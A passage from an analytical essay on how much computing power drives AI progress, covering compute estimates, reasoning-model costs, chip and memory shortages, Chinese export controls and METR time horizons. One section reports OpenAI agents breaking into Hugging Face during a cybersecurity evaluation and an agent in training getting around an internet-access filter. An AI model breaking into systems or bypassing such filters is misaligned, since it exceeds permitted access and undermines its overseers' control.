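On the published numbers, log-odds rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and compute contributed 2.9. Compute's contribution exceeds the total because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for a model of its size. This result relies on a compute figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed. Mertens and colleagues took the underlying figures for model size and training data from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they warn that its estimates are very uncertain.

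The figure is probably too high. A comment in the forum discussion *How to update if pre training is dead* puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 100 to 200 times that of a recent DeepSeek model, which used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That gives 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. This range fits better with Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which estimates that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

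Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and report that scaling still dominates. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, listed at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion parameters for every training token, but only 37 billion are active for each token. The correct total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times lower. Their table for this comparison also contains an arithmetic error. The contributions add up to 1.2, but the printed total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply 1.8.

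The next table keeps their coefficients and changes only the compute figures.

| Change in log-odds since Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5, as published | GPT-4.5, lower estimate | DeepSeek-V3, active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 5,000× | 360× to 710× | 4× |
| From compute | +2.9 | +2.0 to +2.3 | +0.5 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
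| Remainder | −1.3 | −0.4 to −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Total | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.8 |

Compute still contributes the most to GPT-4.5's gain, but it accounts for only about a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's. The recalculation is rough, because correcting every model of this design would also change the coefficients. Even so, the check that Mertens and colleagues offer as reassurance is evidence against their conclusion.

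The regression's starting point also matters. Llama 2 70B leads the earliest period only because the comparison leaves out GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. According to the newsletter analysis *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 used about 10 times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. So the compute of OpenAI's largest models grew about tenfold in the period for which the regression shows 5,000-fold growth at the frontier. Epoch AI reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute.

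The 7.5-fold estimate for shared progress is no more reliable. Nearly all of that progress appears between the earliest and middle periods, and none between the middle and latest. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, which are the closest to the frontier, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. The estimate for shared progress in that group is about 51-fold, with a very wide margin of error.

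### Whether the compute caused the scores

A regression can show that models with more compute score higher, but not what would happen if a given developer received more chips. The developer term removes lasting differences between companies but not changes within a company. A company that raises a lot of money tends to train larger models, hire better researchers and buy better data in the same year, so the compute coefficient includes some of the benefit of the researchers and the data.

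Random errors in the compute figures have the opposite effect, flattening the estimated slope and making compute look less important than it is. Such errors must be common, because Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as six times parameters times tokens, using many token counts collected by hand from company pages.

Inventions that help more at larger scale, such as the Transformer in the experiments above, are harder to account for. If developers adopt one and then enlarge their training runs, a regression will attribute the growing benefit to compute. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the compute coefficient rose over time. The estimate rose from 0.64 in the earliest period to 0.80 in the latest. This increase wasn't statistically significant, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a rise of that size.

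The analysis also left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because there was no data on the compute they used at run time. When they are included, frontier progress depends less on training compute, although training compute remains the largest factor. The omission has become more serious since March 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

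### GPT-5 and the compute it didn't use

Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than even GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Staying on the earlier trend of hundredfold increases would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

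The newsletter analysis found that GPT-4.5 fell on or above the scaling trend set by eight Llama 3 models, so the model didn't show that scaling had stopped working. Meta released those eight models within eight months, so their methods barely differed. GPT-4.5's problem was that a competitor had found a cheaper way to make a product people wanted. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and regarded that as a disaster.

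Post-training, which follows pre-training and now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was the cheaper way to improve performance. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

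OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because, according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time, training tasks and experimental compute. Reinforcement learning runs the model repeatedly, so each trial takes more compute with a larger model, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon. If Epoch AI is right, a shortage of compute was one reason the training run was small.

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The $5 billion includes a guess about how OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over several years. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the 2024 compute went to experiments. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that a developer can make progress without a larger final training run, but it doesn't show that a developer can do so with a fixed stock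 of hardware.

### Longer reasoning at run time

Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the benefit of this compute from the benefit of the extra training. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed Anthropic had built it from. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths of reasoning and measured how far below it the older model fell at the same length. That gap is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement came from reasoning for longer.

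| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens, so each answer cost up to 30 times as much. The older model couldn't have made good use of those tokens. As Ord says, reinforcement learning taught the new model how to use them, so most of the gains in the second column needed both the training and the run-time compute. The shares show where the costs arise, but not how much of the gain would have remained without the training.

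### Ord and Epoch AI on the price of progress

Ord argues more broadly that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On the AIME mathematics contest, 100 times the run-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Because the graphs plot compute on a logarithmic scale, half the slope means that the same gain requires twice as many factors of ten, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

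Ord found the same pattern in later models. OpenAI's o3 had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. At that rate, matching the gain from a given increase in run-time compute takes roughly the square of that increase in reinforcement learning. To compare this with pre-training, Ord uses two studies that equate 100 times the pre-training compute, the usual step between numbered GPTs, with about 1,000 times the run-time compute. Matching one such step would therefore take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

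Early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute only because developers started from almost none. A tenfold increase that takes reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute raises the total by less than a tenth. xAI's launch chart suggests that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training. From that level, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further one multiplies it by nearly 10. Ord expected reinforcement learning to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5, and then little more at an affordable price.

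Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new AI abilities are often expensive to use at first but don't stay expensive. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach that score in December. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of using a given ability generally falls 5 to 10 times a year because of smaller models, shorter reasoning and better chips. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

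Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure fragile. It comes from slopes read off a few points on graphs whose axes originally had no numbers, and better algorithms can change those slopes. In one study, an improved reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, although at much smaller scale. Doubling the slope in Ord's example would cut the requirement from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. His million-fold figure is even less certain because it multiplies this uncertain ratio by another.

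Epoch AI's earlier article on GPT-5 contradicts that figure more directly. In that article, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, but on Ord's ratios it would be only as useful as multiplying pre-training compute by about 1.4. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI counts the benefits of longer reasoning as benefits of the post-training that makes it possible, while Ord counts them separately.

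Ord and Epoch AI are largely measuring different things about cost. Ord is right about what the newest abilities cost when they first appear, and Epoch AI is right that the same abilities soon become cheap. METR (2026) distinguishes the score an AI reaches when its user spends freely from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. Raising the first can be very expensive even while the second falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, while the price of any given level of performance fell very fast. If a new ability costs 100 times as much to run as the old one, and its price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it will cost what the old one did in two to three years.

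The remaining disagreement is over whether frontier models are getting more expensive relative to the work they do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord raises the possibility that the cost of frontier agents is growing faster than the length of the tasks they complete. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues from METR's data that it isn't, because the ratio of AI cost to human cost for the same task hasn't increased across successive frontier models at their 50% time horizons. The horizons still double about every three months when spending per task is capped at one thirty-second of the human cost.

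This is strong evidence against the idea that recent progress comes merely from using more compute at run time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains how the misunderstanding can arise. A model that works for a day will use more compute than one that works for an hour, even if it uses no more per hour than before. Larger tasks still increase demand for the world's chips, because people have more reasons to run an AI that can do them.

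### How fast efficiency improves in a year

Earlier estimates had algorithmic efficiency roughly tripling each year. Newer ones are higher and much further apart.

Comparing models from different years is difficult because the benchmarks change. Anson Ho and others address this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and fitting

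score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% and α measures how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method puts models that never took the same test on one scale, provided that a single number can describe an AI's ability. Ho's resulting estimate is that efficiency improves about 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. A value of 1 would mean no improvement at all.

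In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This fall is called catch-up progress. The researcher measures it by grouping models by capability and tracking the compute used within each group. An inefficient early model such as xAI's Grok 3 can make the later fall look steeper, so the researcher prefers the median across groups. The data leave out proprietary models whose compute is unknown, which the researcher thinks more likely makes the estimate too low than too high.

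| Estimate | Gain per year | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | Average gain shared by all developers |
| Ho and others | about 6× (1 to 50) | Efficiency on a combined capability scale |
| Catch-up estimate | 16× to 60× | Compute needed to match an earlier level |

The first figure spreads the 7.5-fold gain over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of the two periods.

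In the data Mertens and colleagues collected, the rate of efficiency progress depends heavily on how it is measured. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro shrank 50-fold among major developers and 8,000-fold with small developers included. These falls come to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, while the same dataset gives 3.5-fold a year for shared progress. A record low comes from whichever model happened to be the most efficient, so it falls much faster than the average.

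Followers also benefit from knowing that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which set the 50-fold record, is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model, and its total of 10^21.4 FLOP excludes the compute used to train the larger one. Epoch AI points out that the same omission can affect the figure for any small model that learns from text written by a bigger one. It also notes that small models trained this way tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so some of the measured gain may not be real.

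The 60-fold figure therefore doesn't belong in a forecast of when someone will *first* build an AGI. In the earlier example, AGI needed 1,000 times today's effective compute and hardware grew threefold a year. Ho's central estimate would put AGI 2.4 years away in that case, and the ends of his range would put it 6.3 and 1.4 years away. Catch-up progress affects how soon others could build an AGI, or run one cheaply, after the first developer has paid the full cost.

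### The models of 2026

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the next flagship GPT would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months and would soon match pre-training compute, after which scaling it further would mean a larger training run overall. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 series, but it doesn't publish the compute figures needed to check the prediction. Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute is still for Grok 4, from 2025.

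Outsiders have to guess how much compute was used to get the newest results. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from spring 2026, did unusually well on tasks that require long independent work. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cause might be a one-time increase in training compute too large to repeat. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic credited human research and said it couldn't publish the details, but suggests that larger-scale training probably contributed as well.

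METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its report of 5 November 2026. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but called that number very uncertain.

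The public can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

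METR's finding also concerns only the *growth rate* of *training* compute. Training runs could have kept growing at their old pace and contributed as much each year as before. The AI systems that help Anthropic's researchers also run on chips, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

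## Shortages and limits on supply

Anthropic's rising bills show how much compute the company managed to buy, but not how much more it would have used. Shortages are better evidence of unmet demand because they show up in rental prices, usage caps and withdrawn products. Shortages are mostly relevant to the claim that compute limits the pace of AI progress.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In 2024, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, the source of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP figure above, Epoch AI examined whether supply could keep up with that rate until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

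| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several regions | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside clusters | Signal speeds of current equipment | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

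Epoch AI expected developers to run into the power limit first. Its estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on a cluster that drew up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, lower-precision arithmetic by 2 and longer runs by 3. The larger run would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts, which is about six times what a large aluminium smelter draws.

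Chips came second. The same run would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

How much data limits training depends on which kinds of data are used. The indexed web holds about 30 times as much text as the largest known training set of 2024. Training on all of it would take about 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP, because under the Chinchilla rule the model would also be 30 times as large. Training beyond that scale would require images, video or text written by AI.

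The last limit is the time each training update takes. A model updates its parameters after each batch of text, and every update has to wait for signals to pass through the network's layers and between chips. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size the extra text teaches the model little, which limits how much useful training fits into a few months. This limit is still far off, since even the low estimate puts it at about 6,000 times the compute of Grok 4.

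Grok 4's training compute was almost exactly on the study's path, since fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 gives about 5 × 10^26 by July 2025. Another 400-fold increase at that rate would take until late 2029. The study didn't assess whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars this would cost. Epoch AI still considered the growth feasible in a follow-up, *AI in 2030*, and listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the likeliest reasons for a slowdown.

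### Which limits have moved

Power has grown faster than the study assumed. Its central case gave the best-supplied American developer about 10 GW in 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, and that it forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If OpenAI meets its forecast, it will reach the study's 2030 level about three years early. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

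Building permission and grid connections have become harder to get, though. By one count in Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data centre projects in 2025. In April 2026 Maine's legislators voted to ban new data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. The 2024 study found that new power plants waited five years on average to join the American grid, and that transmission lines took about ten years to complete. Some developers now avoid the wait by generating their own electricity.

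In spring 2026, the analyst Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. The study had ranked power as a tighter limit than chips, but its ranking was for 2030, so power could still become the tighter limit by then.

An AI chip needs three scarce things: logic circuits made on the most advanced production lines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside them, and a packaging process that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's packaging capacity, but only about 12% of advanced logic. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, could package about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 a year later. That increase of nearly 90% exceeded the 60% a year it had planned.

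Memory therefore replaced packaging as the main bottleneck during 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes this mainly to newer chips holding far more memory. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes, more than double the capacity of its earlier H200. Spending on components by the four designers rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

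The switch from one bottleneck to another fits a wider pattern, in which AI could grow very fast while it was taking over existing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could easily change over to AI designs. Similarly, much of the growth in HBM in 2024 came from production lines that had made ordinary memory. This raised prices for other buyers. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* shows the price of a common type of PC memory rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

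AI companies can still get some additional advanced logic chips by outbidding phone makers for them. But TSMC's most advanced factories were running at full capacity in April 2026, and a new one takes two to three years to build. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will also need the newest production lines. Hardware suppliers have raised their investment by only half since 2024, while their largest customers have tripled theirs.

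The evidence on data has changed least. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that natural text will run out around when growth in training compute slows, between 2027 and 2029. Reinforcement learning needs less human text, but how far it can make up for the shortage depends on whether it can teach models new abilities. The post suggests that it mostly brings out abilities they already have.

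### The shortage of 2026

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned in November 2025 that a lack of compute was limiting growth, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Customers noticed the shortage the following spring. In March, Anthropic began restricting access to its tools at busy times, and OpenAI abruptly shut down its video generator, Sora. In April, Anthropic's service was down for about 30 minutes a day, and users of its coding tool, Claude Code, reached their usage caps sooner than expected. GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, stopped accepting new subscribers to its programming assistant on 20 April. According to Second Thoughts, Anthropic's attempts to free capacity accidentally made Claude Code worse at least three times, and one of these faults lasted over a month.

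Rental prices are stronger evidence of a shortage than complaints are. Hindustan Times reports that the price of renting an H100 rose around 30% between November 2025 and late April 2026. The H100 dates from 2022, and chips that old normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, but customers who couldn't get the newer chips were bidding for the old ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that the cost of Nvidia computing time rose 48% "in recent months", but doesn't name the chip.

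Other parts ran short too. By April the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had sold most of their supply for 2026. Ordinary processors (CPUs) were also becoming scarce, because AI agents use them to coordinate their work. Morgan Stanley estimates that agents need one CPU for every AI chip, whereas chatbots need one for every twelve.

Yet the world probably had enough AI chips at the end of 2025 to handle all the requests people were making. Epoch AI calculated how fast the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by then could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters:

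| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

All providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, which these chips could have handled for short and medium requests. Agents make long requests because they keep rereading documents and their own earlier work. At the longest length in the table, the same chips generate a fortieth as many tokens. A shift towards agents can therefore cause a shortage even if the number of users stays the same.

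Many of the chips also belonged to companies other than those whose AI models customers wanted to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had only 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Including the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, the total was probably still below half. OpenAI and Anthropic have since gained compute faster than the industry, partly by renting it from others. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for itself.

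The leading AI developers can't outgrow the world's supply of compute indefinitely by taking a larger share of it. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two leaders start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production.

The shortage hadn't ended by late November 2026. On 2 November ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Calls RAM In Home PCs 'Terrible' Amid Global Memory Shortage* (2026) reported that scarce memory was still raising the price of phones and computers. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated on 18 November, refers to demand that "continues to outstrip supply". Sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant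 and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales show up in Nvidia's accounts.

### Slower service or slower research

The caps and outages limited service to customers, but none of them suggests that a company lacked the chips to train a model or run a copy of it. If Broadband Breakfast is right that OpenAI redirected Sora's compute to core services, even the closing of Sora mostly moved compute from some customers to others. Any effect on discovery is harder to see because companies rarely publish how they divide their chips.

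The most detailed account covers OpenAI in 2024. The $5 billion for research and development mentioned earlier combines $3 billion for training, from press reports based on investor documents, with Epoch AI's estimate of $2 billion for other research. The same reports gave $1.8 billion for inference. The documents date from September 2024, so they include a projection for the final quarter. They presumably exclude what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

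*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared this with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Figures for Anthropic come from press reports that Epoch AI collected.

| Developer | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Research share | Final runs as share of research |
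|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | not known |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

The last column covers slightly different months and measures spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

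The share of OpenAI's compute spending that goes to research seems to have fallen since. Press reports put the company's total compute spending for 2025 at $16 billion, and Epoch AI's figure of $9 billion for research is about 56% of that. Spending on research compute still rose by 80%. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute. If only a third of that went to research, and every chip cost 30% more to rent, OpenAI's researchers would still have over 40% more compute than in 2025.

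Anthropic's compute supply appears to have been tighter. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which implies about $4.4 billion of sales in the quarter if growth was steady. In 2025 it spent 60% of its revenue on compute to serve customers. At that ratio, serving customers would have taken about $2.6 billion of the roughly $3 billion Anthropic spent on compute that quarter, leaving less than half of what it spent on research compute in an average quarter of 2025. Anthropic may have avoided this squeeze by serving each request more cheaply, and the usage caps would have helped. Its compute spending then reportedly doubled in the second quarter.

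There is direct evidence that shortages have slowed service, but only circumstantial evidence that they have slowed research. The two are also becoming harder to separate, because researchers increasingly use the same models as customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month.

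### Chinese developers under export controls

A comparison of similar research teams with very different amounts of compute would be more informative, and American controls on exports of advanced chips to China have created something like one. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. At the end of 2024 the controls also cut off most of China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, in 2026, and will have 11 times as much by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

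DeepSeek's engineers wrote about designing their model around the limits of the H800 chip. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States. The delivery company Meituan is more optimistic, and claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. Chinese chips come with unstable, poorly documented software, so in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects developers to keep preferring Western chips and to accept higher costs when they can't get them.

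According to the companies' published accounts, research compute made up 45% of MiniMax's total expenses and 59% of Z.ai's. Both companies spent several times their revenue on it.

China lags much less in model performance than in hardware. Most of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is a rough measure of China's lag. It has been about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On cybersecurity tasks, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026.

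OpenAI's $5 billion for research and development was 23 times what Z.ai spent in a year and 35 times what MiniMax spent. If a developer's results depended only on its own compute, and everyone's compute grew fourfold a year, the two would trail OpenAI by more than two years. A lag of four months is about a seventh of that, so either methods matter far more than this simple model allows, or matching a result takes much less compute than reaching it first.

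There is good evidence for the second explanation. A follower can train on the output of the leader's model and skip the experiments that failed. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Denain and Wu reason that a company that skips experiments should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is nearly the same as OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video generator, and could be as low as 12% without it. Three companies are too few to settle the matter.

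Chinese developers also have more compute than the controls were meant to allow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. The difference of about $3 billion would buy at most about 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each. That is more than the capacity of the Horinger site, but only about half a percent of the world's stock. Renting may matter more than smuggling, since MiniMax rents all its research compute and Z.ai most of it, and rented chips can be in another country.

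MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai earned $27 million in the first half, so neither could have matched OpenAI's spending even if it had also been free to buy any chip. Some Chinese developers may also be aiming for cheap models that many people can run, rather than the highest scores. Benchmarks tend to overstate the ability of models trained on another model's output, so the lag is probably longer than measured.

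The comparison is therefore evidence about whether there is enough hardware for *training*. A company with a few percent of a leader's research budget can come close to the leader's results within months, once the leader has shown how. The comparison is much weaker evidence about *discovery*, because the Chinese developers didn't have to make most of the discoveries. Their lag has widened slightly, as one would expect if compute were holding them back, but the change is too small to be strong evidence.

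A change in export controls would better test whether compute limits progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If Chinese developers' lag shrank soon after such a sale, with no change in what they could learn from others, compute would be the obvious explanation.

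### OpenAI's training pauses

A security incident, rather than a shortage of chips or ideas, limited the pace of OpenAI's largest training runs for part of August and September 2026. In July, the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

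A second pause followed in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped all other tool-use training of its most capable models. The company said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI paused for safety reasons both times, and more hardware wouldn't have shortened either pause.

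## Forecasts and their compute assumptions

OpenAI's pauses delayed its largest models by weeks, but slower growth in the whole industry's compute could delay progress by years. Some forecasters have calculated the possible delay. The most explicit calculation uses METR's time horizon, now a common measure of how fast AI is improving.

### What a time horizon measures

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, regardless of how long the model takes.

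A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. In spring 2026, it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. The model's 80% horizon was 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its new table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

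METR updated the plot again on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results for AI research tasks. Newsroom America reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models did worse on judgement than on coding. The models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Time-horizon forecasts therefore apply mainly to work whose results are easy to check.

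### From compute growth to horizon growth

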